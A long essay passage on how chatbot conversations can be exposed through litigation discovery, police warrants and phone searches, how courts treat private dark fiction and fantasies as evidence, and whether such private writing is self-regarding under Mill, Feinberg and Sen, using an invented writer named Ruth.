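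The larger number in the table comes from a second order. On 9 March 2026, Wang told OpenAI to produce another 88 million anonymous chats, which the company had recently discovered (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026, *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*). With the first 20 million, they make up the 108 million that Christakis reports. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) explains that the 88 million chats date from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles, so they may give the plaintiffs their best chance of finding copied text. Wang left the details of the handover, including privacy safeguards, to a confidential meeting between the parties, so outsiders can't tell whether these chats have the same protection as the first 20 million.

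### The dispute over deletion, and the case now

In July 2026 the newspapers asked the court to punish OpenAI for how it had handled evidence. In *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI* (2026), the News Plaintiffs ask the judge, among other things, to tell the jury that the company deleted billions of output logs. A lawyer for several of the papers also accuses OpenAI of misrepresenting, for two years, its ability to search its logs and training data. An OpenAI spokesman called the allegations "blatantly false", according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI faces sanctions bid* (2026). In August the company told the court that it had not violated the preservation order, as Moreno (2026) reported in *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*.

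The motion also matters to chatbot users who have no connection to the Times. Deleting old chats protects their conversations from courts and thieves, but if a judge penalises OpenAI for deleting chats, other providers that expect lawsuits will have a reason to keep more of them.

Both sides have asked Stein to decide the main dispute without a trial. He had not ruled by 2 November (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). A ruling is not expected until 2027, according to the Standard's *NYT alleges Microsoft, OpenAI knew using news content was theft*. Even if OpenAI wins, the newspapers' lawyers will already have had access to the chats.

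### Ruth's own lawsuit

In the copyright case, the lawyers asked a company for strangers' chats. Someone suing Ruth would be more interested in Ruth's chats, and could ask her for them directly.

Suppose Ruth is getting divorced. During discovery, her husband's lawyer can demand records relevant to the case. If the couple are arguing about hidden savings, the lawyer might ask for chats about money and never learn of the chapter. But if they are fighting over custody and her husband says she has violent fantasies, the lawyer might ask for any violent stories she has written. Her lawyer could object, and the judge would decide whether the chapter was relevant.

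The same could happen in a dispute with an employer. If Ruth claimed that her former boss had dismissed her unfairly, the company could ask for every chat that mentioned him. That would include the chapter if she had based Daniel on him and used his real name.

Waldvogel and De Vynck describe two cases that show how extensive such searches can be. In one, a teenager identified as R.K.C. had sued several social media companies, claiming their apps had addicted him and damaged his mental health. In October 2024, when he was 14, he asked ChatGPT what his father had meant by a remark about a million-dollar settlement. The companies' lawyers put that question and other intimate chats into the public court record. The boy's lawyer says the chats had no bearing on how the case was resolved.

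The other case involved a tyre salesman in Michigan, whose former employer accused him of taking its customers to a rival. His lawyer volunteered a complete search of his devices to show that he had nothing to hide. The employer found that he had asked ChatGPT, after the case began, whether Yahoo could recover an email he had deleted. In August 2026 the judge called his conduct "compelling evidence" that he had intentionally held back information, and ordered him to pay some of the employer's legal fees.

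Ruth's lawyer could avoid the first mistake by agreeing only to a search for relevant chats. Ruth should also avoid deleting the chapter once a lawsuit has started or looks likely, because an opponent who might never have cared about a horror story could use its deletion against her.

### A phone handed to the police

Police often get the chats that appear in criminal cases from the user's phone, with the user's permission. Michael Price of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers told The Washington Post that most people agree when officers ask. People can generally refuse unless the police have a warrant, because the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches.

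Police suspected a student in Missouri of damaging 17 cars in a campus car park. When officers came to see him, he agreed to let them search his phone. They found a ChatGPT conversation from the night of the damage in which he described smashing cars and asked whether anyone could know it was him. The police arrested him several days later because of those messages. He pleaded guilty and received five years of probation.

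Ruth might agree for a more innocent reason. If she had witnessed a road accident and the police wanted to see her photos, she might unlock her phone and hand it over without thinking about the chatbot app. An officer who opened the app could find her story about a man in a cellar among chats about recipes. A temporary or deleted chat would not appear there, though a forensic examination of the phone might still recover a copy.

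### A warrant for one account

Police usually need stronger legal authority than a subpoena to get chats from the provider. A subpoena is a formal demand for records that a prosecutor or lawyer can often issue without a judge's approval. A search warrant requires a judge to find probable cause, meaning good reason to expect evidence of a crime.

Under its policy, OpenAI gives police the content of chats only in response to "a valid warrant or equivalent". Pfefferkorn's *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* argues that American law requires this anyway. The Stored Communications Act protects the contents of electronic communications that companies store. For more than 20 years, courts have treated the data that passes between a person's browser and a website as electronic communications, even though no second person takes part. They have also counted search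 queries and information typed into online forms as contents. Prompts look much like these, and the chatbot's replies also carry the substance of the exchange.

The government seems to agree. A Homeland Security agent cited the act when applying for a warrant to search OpenAI's records, though Pfefferkorn concedes that the agent may have copied the wording from a standard form. The FBI also used a warrant to get a suspect's Grok prompts from xAI. But xAI's policy mentions "a subpoena, court order, or warrant", so xAI doesn't clearly promise to insist on a warrant, and Ruth has a firmer assurance on ChatGPT.

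With a warrant for her account, the authorities could obtain the chapter, the prompt in which she said it was just for her, and any deleted copy OpenAI still held. Christakis warns that deleting chats or using temporary ones may not help if the authorities have already sent a preservation request, which asks the provider to keep the data while they seek a warrant.

The police would first need a reason to suspect a writer, and a chapter she wrote with a chatbot can't give them one if they have never seen it. But if they were investigating her for tax fraud and asked for a year of her chats, they might find the chapter among them. A warrant limited to chats about her finances would make that less likely.

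### A list of everyone who typed a prompt

The Homeland Security agent didn't know who the suspect was. He knew of a prompt the suspect had entered and the reply to it, and wanted OpenAI to identify the suspect's account. Pfefferkorn points out that a company able to find one account this way could presumably list every account that had entered a given prompt. Lawyers call a demand for such a list a reverse-prompt warrant.

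If police found a man locked in a cellar and had no suspect, they might ask OpenAI to name everyone who in the past year had asked ChatGPT about keeping a man captive in a cellar. The list would include Ruth, other horror writers, people discussing a film they had just seen and perhaps the kidnapper. Ruth would become a possible suspect because of her story's subject, before anyone had read it.

It is unclear how easily OpenAI could produce the list. In the copyright case, OpenAI told the court that it compresses old chats and would have to decompress and process billions of them to find every mention of The New York Times. That would also be a serious obstacle for the police. But the newspapers accuse OpenAI of misrepresenting its ability to search, and a ruling in their favour would suggest that searching is easier than the company claimed.

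Police already use similar methods with other companies. EFF (2025) describes "keyword" warrants, which police use to identify anyone who typed a particular phrase into a search engine. With geofence warrants, police seek information on every phone in an area at a given time. After Google began complying with geofence warrants, they came to make up more than a quarter of all the warrants it received in the United States. Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer answer them.

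The Supreme Court ruled on a warrant for location data in *Chatrie v. United States* on 29 June 2026. Police investigating a bank robbery had used the warrant to obtain two hours of Okello Chatrie's data from Google. The court held, six to three, that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people don't share private information with third parties "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, thought Chatrie had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the data.

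That reasoning should help chatbot users. If people keep their privacy rights when they let Google record where they go, they should presumably keep them when they type into a chatbot, which can reveal much more about what they think. Kagan's view is also in some tension with Stein's point that ChatGPT users had volunteered their chats, but the two rulings don't directly conflict, because Stein was applying the rules for civil lawsuits, while the Fourth Amendment restricts the government.

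*Chatrie* leaves it unclear whether reverse-prompt warrants are valid. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court geofence ruling expands constitutional privacy protection for electronic records* explains that the justices did not decide whether the geofence warrant itself was valid. Lower courts must decide whether it rested on probable cause and was specific enough about what the police could search. A warrant for the identities of everyone who typed a particular prompt raises the same questions, because the police have no particular reason to suspect most of those people. The law professor Paul Ohm, whose work Pfefferkorn discusses, argues that the Stored Communications Act probably doesn't authorise such searches and that they likely violate the Fourth Amendment.

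Pfefferkorn predicted before the ruling that it wouldn't settle the matter for AI, because many lower courts had read the Supreme Court's previous major decision on digital searches narrowly. The police would very probably need a warrant to get the list with Ruth's name on it, but nobody can yet say whether a judge could lawfully issue one. For now, OpenAI's policy requires demands to "unambiguously identify" the accounts, which gives the company grounds to object.

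### Why there is no AI privilege

A warrant or discovery request normally can't compel disclosure of a legally privileged conversation, such as one between a client and a lawyer. Lawmakers and courts have granted privilege to a few relationships because people need to speak freely in them, even if a court loses useful evidence. They have not granted it to conversations with chatbots. Laura Abelson, a law professor quoted by Waldvogel and De Vynck, thinks any court is "very unlikely" to do so without new legislation.

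Privacy alone does not protect writing from a court order. In the same March 2026 order that covered the 88 million chats, Wang made OpenAI hand over parts of its president's journal. If Ruth had written her chapter in a notebook, a court could order her to produce that too.

The best-known ruling on chatbots and privilege concerns Bradley Heppner, a financial executive who used Claude to think through his defence after learning he was under investigation for fraud. The FBI found about 31 documents recording these chats when it searched his home, according to HSF Kramer's *New York court finds that client chats with Claude are not privileged* (2026). Prosecutors therefore didn't need to ask Anthropic for them.

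Heppner claimed attorney-client privilege, which covers confidential communications with a lawyer for legal advice, and work product protection, which covers material prepared for a lawsuit. In February 2026 Judge Jed Rakoff rejected both claims because Claude is not a lawyer and Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use it. Rakoff did accept that Heppner had been preparing for litigation, had included information from his lawyers and had later shared the documents with them, according to Debevoise's *Judge Rakoff Issues Written Opinion* (2026). A jury convicted Heppner in May.

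In another case, *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a court did protect work product that a litigant had prepared with AI, according to AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner*. The disagreement between the two rulings is narrower than it may sound. Christakis criticises the debate for confusing two questions. The first is whether users have a privilege over the records a provider holds, which they don't. The second, still unsettled, is whether people who prepare for a lawsuit with an AI tool lose the protection their notes would otherwise have.

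There is a good argument for protecting the notes. Work product normally loses its protection when an opponent obtains it or becomes much more likely to, and typing notes into a chatbot doesn't ordinarily do either. But Heppner was a client acting on his own initiative, and a court might reasonably give more protection to work that a lawyer directed. Neither argument helps Ruth, because she wrote her chapter for pleasure rather than for litigation.

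Sam Altman wants lawmakers to go further, arguing that the protection people have with doctors and lawyers "needs to apply to conversations with AI". He has a point, since many people now ask a chatbot what they would once have asked a professional, and may need the answer just as badly. But OpenAI has its own interest in the proposal, because a strong enough privilege could help it withhold chats from people suing it. Doctors and lawyers also accept duties in return for their clients' trust. A lawyer can't use a client's confession to develop a product or choose an advertisement, and an AI provider that wants similar protection should have to accept such limits too.

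The proposal would also have to define which chats it covered. A privilege limited to medical and legal questions would leave out Ruth's chapter, while one that covered every chat would protect her but might also have kept the Missouri student's admission out of court. Lawmakers could instead let courts order the release of creative writing only when it clearly related to the case, which would give Ruth most of what she needs without hiding confessions.

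### How often courts and police obtain chats

The Washington Post's count of 12 court cases in two years came from public records and local news, while OpenAI's figures come from the government requests it receives. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts, over four times as many as in the same period of 2024. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is roughly one account in ten million. OpenAI reported 146 government requests for content in the first half of 2026, which suggests further growth, though one request can cover several accounts and some requests produce no data.

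Both counts understate how often chats reach investigators or opposing lawyers. Police and litigants don't have to present everything they collect, and a chat that leads somebody to settle or plead guilty may never appear in a court document. Some warrants, including the one to xAI, are sealed.

OpenAI's figures cover only government requests made to the company, so they leave out the Missouri student who unlocked his phone, the tyre salesman whose lawyer offered his devices, and users of other providers, such as Heppner. They also leave out civil orders, although a single one, Wang's first order for ChatGPT logs, covered 20 million chats.

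A warrant served on OpenAI is therefore a remote risk for Ruth. A bitter divorce or an unlocked phone is probably more likely to expose the chapter, but nobody publishes a count of such cases.

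## How courts treat dark writing kept for private use

If Ruth's chapter ever reaches a courtroom, her lawyer could use the words "just for me" in two ways. If the text itself were illegal, the lawyer could argue that the law lets people keep such material for private use. If it were legal but the other side wanted to use it against her, the lawyer could argue that writing a story doesn't mean she planned to act on it.

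Ruth is unlikely to need the argument about illegal text in the United States. American law treats a work as obscene, and so outside the constitutional protection of free speech, only if it passes a three-part test:

- The average person, applying community standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to a prurient interest, meaning an unhealthy interest in sex.
- It depicts or describes sexual conduct in a patently offensive way.
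- It lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

Ruth's chapter contains no sex, so it isn't obscene, however cruel it is. But the obscenity test applies to writing about sex as well as images of it, so someone who asks for sexually explicit dark fiction has more reason to care how courts treat private possession.

### What Americans may keep at home

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969). Police found three reels of obscene film in a man's home, and a jury convicted him under a state law that carried one to five years in prison. The Court ruled for him, writing that the government "has no business" deciding what people read or watch when they are alone at home. The Court also rejected Georgia's claim that the state could ban possession to protect his mind.

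Later rulings kept this right narrow. A federal appeals court reviewed them in an August 2026 opinion, reproduced in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026). In the early 1970s, the Supreme Court held that the right to keep obscene material at home doesn't include a right to have someone sell or give it to you. The right also doesn't cover carrying such material across state lines or importing it, even for private use. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Supreme Court let states punish people for possessing sexual images of real children at home, because the images record the children's abuse.

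Lower courts have also upheld punishment for receiving obscene material. CounselStack's *United States v. Eddie Seaton* covers a 2025 appeal by a man whom a jury had convicted of receiving obscene anime images. He argued that the images showed no real children, but the court held that the Constitution doesn't protect obscene images whether or not they show real children.

The distinction between keeping and receiving matters for chatbots because a hosted chatbot sends its text to the user over the internet. If a story were obscene, *Stanley* might protect the copy on the user's laptop, but prosecutors might still charge her for receiving it. The provider would have less protection than the user, even if she had typed "just for me," because her right to keep a text doesn't give anyone else a right to supply it.

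### Images made on a laptop

Prosecutors say Steven Anderegg installed the image generator Stable Diffusion on his own laptop and used it to make obscene images of children. They concede that the images show no actual child. They also say he sent some to a minor on Instagram, whose parent company, Meta, reported the messages in October 2023. They charged him with producing, distributing and possessing the images, and with transferring obscene material to a minor.

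In February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed only the possession charge, as Tech Policy Press' *Court Rules That Constitution Protects Private Possession of AI-Generated CSAM* (child sexual abuse material) explains. The appeals court upheld that decision on 25 August 2026.

The government had argued that people could use such images to groom children, that the images might make abuse seem normal, that banning them would shrink the market for images of real children, and that realistic AI images make it harder to prove that a picture shows a real child. The appeals court replied that the Supreme Court had rejected all four arguments in 2002, when it struck down a broader ban on computer-generated images. That ruling left room for the government to show a much stronger link between such images and abuse, but the government had only repeated its old arguments. The judges looked at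 some of the research themselves and found it inconclusive. Two of the three wrote that they would welcome guidance from the Supreme Court because AI images have become so realistic.

The ruling gives limited protection. Anderegg still faces the charges of making and sending the images, and the court did not need to decide whether a person may make such an image at home and show it to nobody. Someone has to generate an AI image before anyone can keep it, so a right to possess it gives little protection to a person the government can prosecute for making it. The decision binds federal trial courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, and the statute covers pictures, not text.

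The government also argued that *Stanley* didn't apply because the laptop had crossed state lines and Anderegg had downloaded the software. The court was not persuaded because Stanley's films had almost certainly crossed state lines too. If Anderegg had used an online service, prosecutors could have tried charging him with receiving each image.

### Canada's test, applied to a chatbot

Canadian law defines private use more precisely. In *R. v. Sharpe* (2001), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld a ban on possessing child pornography, which applies to writing as well as pictures, but made two exceptions. One covers certain recordings of lawful sexual activity that a person made or appears in. The other covers a text or picture that the accused created alone, holds alone and keeps only for personal use. The judges feared that without this second exception, the law would punish people merely for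 putting their thoughts on paper.

A Saskatchewan appeal judge discussed this exception in 2022, in a passage quoted by Criminal Notebook, a reference site on Canadian criminal law. The judge accepted that such material can still do harm by "fueling fantasies", but considered the requirement that it be self-created and "remain completely private" a major factor in the decision to allow it.

Ruth's chapter is about a grown man, so she wouldn't need the exception. The exception's conditions are still a useful check on what she means by "just for me".

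Ruth may have trouble showing that she created the chapter alone. The exception exists to protect people's own thoughts, and she typed a few lines while the model wrote the rest. Her lawyer could argue that "alone" means without another person, and that a chatbot is no more a person than a typewriter is, although a typewriter doesn't supply the plot. Owen could make a better claim to authorship because he revised his lighthouse scene 300 times, but his persistence might look worse to a safety reviewer.

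The writer isn't the only one who holds the text, because the provider has a copy that some of its staff can open. Her lawyer might compare the provider to a bank that rents out safe-deposit boxes, since a customer's papers stay private there. The comparison is weak for an ordinary chatbot account, because a bank doesn't scan the papers or use them to improve its products. It works better when the chatbot runs on sealed hardware that the provider can't see into.

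The condition about her purpose is the easiest to meet. Her assurance in the prompt is some evidence that she wanted the chapter only for herself, though she would lose this defence if she later posted it. The provider may train on the chapter, but that is the provider's purpose, not hers.

| How the text was written | Created alone? | Held alone? |
|---|---|---|
| By hand in a notebook | Yes | Yes |
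| By the user, with an online chatbot correcting the spelling | Probably | Doubtful |
| By an online chatbot, from a short prompt | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| By a model on the user's own computer, from a short prompt | Doubtful | Yes |

These are interpretations of a judgment more than twenty years older than today's chatbots, and a Canadian court might read it differently. If the court took "completely private" literally, almost nothing written on an ordinary chatbot account would qualify.

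*Stanley* protects possession at home, so an American may keep an obscene story there even if a stranger wrote it. Canada's exception depends on who made the work and who else has it, so it wouldn't cover a stranger's story that fell under the ban. England and Wales are stricter than either country about pictures. Under the Coroners and Justice Act 2009, possessing certain pornographic drawings or computer-generated images of children is a crime even at home, and even for the person who made them.

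### Violent fantasies and a kidnapping charge

Most dark fiction is legal, so a writer has more reason to worry that a prosecutor could use it as evidence than that writing it is a crime. The judge first decides whether the jury may see the text. If the jury sees it and convicts, a court may also have to decide whether there was enough evidence for the verdict, because a text can be admissible and still prove very little.

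Gilberto Valle, a New York police officer, chatted with other members of an online fetish community about sexual violence against women he knew, including his wife. A jury convicted him of conspiracy to kidnap, but the trial judge overturned the verdict in 2014. According to CounselStack's *United States v. Valle*, the judge had to decide whether a reasonable jury could find that Valle and the others had made a genuine agreement to kidnap particular women and specifically intended to carry it out.

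The government appealed and lost, according to Justia's summary of *United States v. Valle* (2015). In the appeals court's opinion, Parker (2015) acknowledged that the internet makes it harder to tell fantasy from criminal intent but insisted that there is still a line between them. Prosecutors had argued that the chats, taken at face value, were enough. The court answered that the link between fantasy and intent is "too tenuous" for fantasy alone to prove anything, and that the remaining evidence was too weak, according to extracts published by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy.

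Valle's chats were in some ways more worrying than Ruth's chapter, because he discussed real women with real people who might have helped him. A chatbot can't join a conspiracy, so prosecutors couldn't charge Ruth with one over a session that involved nobody else. They could still use such a session to support a different charge, as they did with the Florida man who had told ChatGPT he would kill his ex-girlfriend and was also sending her anonymous texts.

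A writer who wins on *Valle*'s reasoning may first have to hear a prosecutor read her work aloud in court. The jurors in Valle's trial read his chats and convicted him, and judges intervened only afterwards. The court took the "too tenuous" line from one judge's separate opinion in *United States v. Curtin* (2007), but the majority in that case held that stories a defendant was carrying could help to show his intent. It ordered a new trial only because the trial judge had let the jury see some of the stories without first reading them all.

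### The picture of a burning city

In October 2025, federal prosecutors charged Jonathan Rinderknecht over a brush fire that started above Los Angeles on New Year's Day. They said it smouldered underground for six days and then re-emerged as the Palisades fire, which killed 12 people. According to Landymore's *Suspect Fantasized About Arson on ChatGPT Before Setting Deadly Fire*, the complaint cited two prompts he had typed into ChatGPT. In July 2024, he asked for a "dystopian painting" of a crowd fleeing a burning forest while rich people watched and laughed behind a gate. On the night of the fire, around the time he reported it, he asked whether a person is at fault if their cigarettes start a fire.

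He asked the cigarette question, which wasn't fiction, within minutes of the fire, and prosecutors argued that he was building an alibi. He had asked for the painting more than five months earlier. That request might show what he thought of the rich, but he didn't mention a hillside, a lighter or a date in it.

In April 2026 a judge refused to exclude evidence that investigators had gathered with search warrants, including the ChatGPT pictures (Clough, 2026, *Palisades Fire Suspect Can't Toss Warrants, ChatGPT Images*). That ruling meant only that the government had obtained the evidence lawfully. In May Judge Anne Hwang barred prosecutors from showing the pictures at trial, according to the Associated Press (2026). Rinderknecht's lawyer, Steve Haney, had called them "very, very prejudicial". Under the federal rules, a judge can exclude relevant evidence if the risk of unfairly prejudicing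 the jury substantially outweighs its value as proof.

But the jurors did see his prompts. They also read a transcript, described in The Straits Times' *ChatGPT pushed back on LA fire suspect's vision of burning city*, in which ChatGPT refused some of his requests as too violent and he swore at it. The transcript could hurt him in a way the finished picture couldn't, because it showed him losing his temper. Someone who argues with a chatbot over a refused scene leaves the same kind of record, even if the scene is never written.

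The Los Angeles Times' *In Palisades fire trial, judge bars evidence of alleged burned Bible* (2026) reports that Hwang also excluded two pieces of evidence about fire in real life as too prejudicial: that he had allegedly burned a Bible, which he had mentioned to ChatGPT, and that he had allegedly threatened to burn down his sister's house. Jurors did learn about the fires he had imagined. They also heard a federal agent agree that investigators had found no searches on his devices about how to start a fire.

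The jury deadlocked in June, with ten of the twelve jurors favouring acquittal. Before the retrial, the defence tried to exclude even descriptions of the pictures. It argued that they were a computer program's output rather than Rinderknecht's own statements, according to Infobae's *El acusado de provocar el trágico incendio de Los Ángeles* (2026). UA.News' *Rinderknecht to be retried in the US over the Palisades fire case* reports that the attempt failed. The argument was stronger for the pictures than for the prompts, which he had written himself.

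At the retrial in November, prosecutors mentioned the burning forests again but said less about his resentment of the rich. Los Angeles Times' *Palisades arson case* (2026) reports that they relied instead on phone location records and new laboratory tests with lighters. The jury convicted him on both remaining counts on 20 November, according to Los Angeles Times' *Palisades arson retrial ends with conviction* (2026). He faces 5 to 40 years in prison, and Hwang will sentence him on 17 March 2027.

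It is unclear how much the imagined fires mattered. The jury that heard more about his anger mostly wanted to acquit him, while the one that heard less convicted him, which suggests that this evidence wasn't decisive. But by then prosecutors had also narrowed the charges and added the tests. IBTimes UK's *Man Who Asked ChatGPT About Cigarette Fire Liability Convicted in Palisades Fire* reports that one juror who favoured acquittal in June doubted that the first fire had smouldered underground for a week, a question that nothing the defendant typed into ChatGPT could have settled.

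Haney told the second jury that his client's angry texts were "evidence of the man, not evidence of the act". The same could be said of the picture, but there was also evidence of the act, since location data put Rinderknecht about 30 feet from the flames. Valle's prosecutors had built their case around his messages, which were weak proof, and they had too little other evidence to make up for that.

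Two prosecutions can show which arguments judges will consider, but not how often dark writing is used against people. Both cases involved frightening accusations and went to trial, but most American criminal cases end in a guilty plea. If a defendant pleads guilty because she dreads a jury reading her stories, no judge has to rule on whether the stories prove anything.

### The rule for song lyrics

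Musicians have faced this problem for years, because prosecutors sometimes present violent rap lyrics as if they were confessions. California responded with the Decriminalizing Artistic Expression Act, in force since January 2023. It covers literature and visual art as well as music. When someone wants to use a creative work as evidence in a criminal case, the judge must treat it as having minimal value as a true account unless at least one of three things applies:

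- The defendant created it close to the time of the crime.
- It is similar enough to the crime.
- It contains factual details that weren't publicly available.

The judge must also consider the risk that jurors will infer from the work that the defendant is violent by nature, or that the work will bring racial bias into the trial. Under the law, judges must start by assuming that creative work is not a confession, but the work isn't banned from court.

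The act might have helped Rinderknecht, but he couldn't rely on it because he was tried in federal court, where federal rules of evidence apply. He had asked for the picture months before the fire, and the reported prompt contained no facts that only the arsonist could have known. Under the act, prosecutors would have had to argue that a burning forest in a painting about inequality was similar enough to a brush fire above a wealthy neighbourhood.

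Suppose that police in California find a man locked in a cellar a week after Ruth writes her chapter, and they suspect her. The timing and subject of the chapter would count against her, but the most damaging evidence would be a detail in it that the police had never made public, such as the brand of the padlock. A detail like that in a song would normally have come from the songwriter, but the chatbot might have made up the brand in Ruth's chapter and matched the real padlock by chance. The court would need to see her prompt as well as the story to know whether the brand came from her.

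## Whether the self-regarding argument survives exposure

A judge can keep Ruth's chapter from a jury without deciding whether it was anyone else's business. Her defenders argue that the chapter affects only her because only she reads it. That premise is unsafe for an ordinary account, since reviewers, thieves and lawyers can all end up reading the chapter. The chapter could still affect only Ruth, because other people can read a story without being harmed. It could also affect others even if nobody else reads it, for example if it taught Ruth how to poison someone.

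### Where Mill drew the line

Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) protects conduct that affects only the person's own interests, or that affects other adults only if they want it to. When conduct damages other people's interests, Mill thinks society may discuss whether interfering would do more good than harm, and may decide that it wouldn't. For example, someone who wins a competitive examination disappoints the other candidates, but Mill sees no reason to protect them from that. So if a leaked chapter hurts somebody, Ruth loses her automatic right to be left alone, but it would still need to be shown that the chatbot should have refused her.

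Mill expected critics to object that almost everything people do affects someone else. A man who drinks, for example, may grieve his family and set a bad example. Mill answered that an act loses its protection when it brings definite damage, or a "definite risk of damage", to a person or the public. He thought society could bear "constructive injury", where the act breaks no specific duty and does not perceptibly hurt any particular person, for the sake of freedom. A leak that gets a real man fired is definite damage. If stories like Ruth's make society a little crueller, that is a constructive injury, unless someone can show whom they hurt.

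Mill did condemn cruelty itself, which he listed among the dispositions that lead people to injure others. But Ruth's taste for torture scenes is weak evidence of such a disposition, since a great many people enjoy crime novels and very few of them commit violent crimes.

What Mill meant by "interests" matters here. The Victorian Web's *The Traditional Interpretation* describes an older reading, in which a self-regarding act has no unwanted effect on anyone else. Hardly any act worth defending would pass that test. Eating meat, for example, may make a strict vegetarian who lives nearby suffer. The philosopher J. C. Rees proposed that an act is self-regarding if it leaves other people's interests alone, even if it affects them in other ways. An act can upset someone because they are sensitive, but whether it damages their interests depends on standards that other people share.

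On Rees's reading, if Ruth's sister finds the chapter and shudders, it has affected her but probably hasn't damaged her interests. But if Ruth named the captive after her former boss and his customers read the chapter, it may well damage his interests, because nearly everyone recognises a good reputation as an interest.

On Rees's reading, interests depend on what a society recognises. A prudish society could therefore recognise an interest in not living near people who read horror, and Mill's principle would then protect the majority he feared. The philosopher Richard Wollheim objected that this made the principle conservative and made it vary between societies. Most leaks raise this problem less, because they threaten interests that people have long recognised, such as safety, reputation and livelihood. The problem is greater when someone writes about a real person who never finds out,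 because there is no settled view on whether that person has lost anything.

### Offence, and people who only hear about it

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg separated harm from offence, which includes disgust, shock and embarrassment. *Harm Principles* explains that he held preventing harm to others to be always an appropriate reason for legal coercion, though other reasons can outweigh it. In *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, Feinberg accepts offence as a reason too, but reluctantly, because people take offence at many innocent things. At a minimum, he would require the material to be likely to offend almost everybody. His example is an obscene billboard in Times Square, which people coming out of the subway would see before they could look away.

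A leaked chat is usually easier to avoid than the billboard. A stranger who opens Ruth's chapter from a search result can close it after a sentence, and Feinberg gave less weight in his later work to offence that people could easily avoid.

Some people would be offended just to know that such stories exist on other people's laptops. MIT OpenCourseWare quotes Feinberg as arguing that those who want to punish harmless acts that nobody witnesses must either appeal to offence or quietly rely on legal moralism, the view that the law may forbid conduct simply because it is immoral. Feinberg rejected legal moralism, partly because the authorities would have to look inside locked rooms to stop people doing harmless but immoral things at home. He thought the loss of privacy would be far too great.

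A chatbot provider's classifier already scans Ruth's chapter, whether or not anyone objects to horror, so checking for one more kind of content would cost little extra. But each flag can send the text to a human reviewer. If a provider flagged harmless stories because they might upset readers, it could expose people to those stories who would not otherwise have read them.

### The neighbour who minds

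Ruth's defenders also call the chapter a Pareto improvement, meaning that it leaves her better off and nobody worse off. This claim is easier to defeat than Mill's, and it can fail even if the chapter never leaks. Suppose Ruth's neighbour Edmund, another invented character, hates the idea of anyone on his street reading about torture. Economists often count people as worse off when the outcome is one they like less. By that measure, the chapter makes Edmund worse off even if Ruth writes it on a computer with no internet connection.

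The economist Amartya Sen (1970) proved in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* that no rule for ranking outcomes can both give people even a small protected sphere of choice and follow every unanimous preference, if the rule has to work for any preferences people might hold.

Ruth and Edmund can illustrate the proof. Suppose there is only one copy of the chapter, and either Ruth reads it, Edmund reads it, or nobody does. Edmund would most like nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than have Ruth read it. Ruth would most like Edmund to read it, because she thinks it would do him good. Her second choice is to read it herself, and her last is for nobody to read it.

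If each of them decides about their own reading, Ruth reading it ranks above nobody reading it, and nobody reading it ranks above Edmund reading it. Yet both of them would rather Edmund read it than Ruth. A rule that respects all of this goes round in a circle:

Ruth reads > nobody reads > Edmund reads > Ruth reads

Two critics replied that liberalism protects a choice only when it doesn't affect other people's welfare, which removes the conflict. Sen (1971) called this liberalism an "empty box", because it protects a person's freedom only when nobody objects.

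Ruth's defenders therefore have to decide whether Edmund's dislike counts. If it does, the Pareto claim is false for almost any story that somebody disapproves of, including romance novels. If enough people shared his dislike, their combined distress could even outweigh Ruth's enjoyment. Her defenders do better to discount it, relying on Mill, who saw "no parity" between a person's attachment to their own opinion and someone else's offence at it. They can then claim that writing the chapter benefits Ruth and damages nobody else's interests. A damaging leak could still refute that claim, though Edmund's disapproval can't.

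### Who loses when the chapter gets out

Ruth often has the most to lose. After a leak, she could be embarrassed, lose a job or get a visit from the police. Mill discusses this kind of risk in *On Liberty* with the example of a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If the bridge is certain to give way and there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, since he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge only might give way, the passer-by should warn him and let him decide.

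Suppose Ruth knew that staff might read her chapter and a court might demand it, and she decided that a good evening's reading was worth the risk. If the chapter leaks and hurts only her, the act was still self-regarding, even though other people have read it.

If Ruth didn't know about the risk, which the surveys suggest is more likely, then she never accepted it, even though the leak still hurts nobody else. The remedy is to warn her, which a chatbot always has time to do, unlike the passer-by at the bridge.

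If Ruth loses her job and can no longer support her son, he suffers too. Mill would blame a parent in that position for failing the child, whatever the cause. He thought a man who ruined his family by putting money that should have gone to them into prudent investments was as much at fault as one who spent it extravagantly. The possible effect on her son gives Ruth a reason to be careful, but it doesn't make writing horror a wrong against him.

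A real person depicted in the story is in a much worse position, because he never accepted the risk of exposure. If the captive is Ruth's former boss, Daniel, he might find a detailed account of his own torture through a search engine, or hear about it from a colleague. He would have good reason to be frightened, and Ruth's assurance that it was only a story might not help much.

Reviewers have consented in some sense, since reading flagged text is their job. Free consent matters on Mill's view, but a worker's consent is less convincing if they had few other jobs to choose from or didn't know what the reading would be like. The Kenyan workers who labelled violent text for OpenAI's filter said the work had left them scarred. Ruth didn't ask anyone to read her chapter, so most of the responsibility lies with the company that assigns it, but that doesn't lessen the reviewer's distress.

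Unwilling readers will usually get over a grim paragraph, though a child or a survivor of abuse might find it harder. If Ruth tells a friend what a link contains and the friend then opens it, she is a willing reader, and Mill would count her among the people who chose to be affected.

The model's other users are the hardest people to identify. One chapter in a training set would almost certainly make no measurable difference to them, so any injury to them would be close to what Mill called constructive. If thousands of such stories did make a model crueller, the damage would be definite, but the provider that chose the training data would be much better placed than Ruth to prevent it.

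### A fantasy that can't leak

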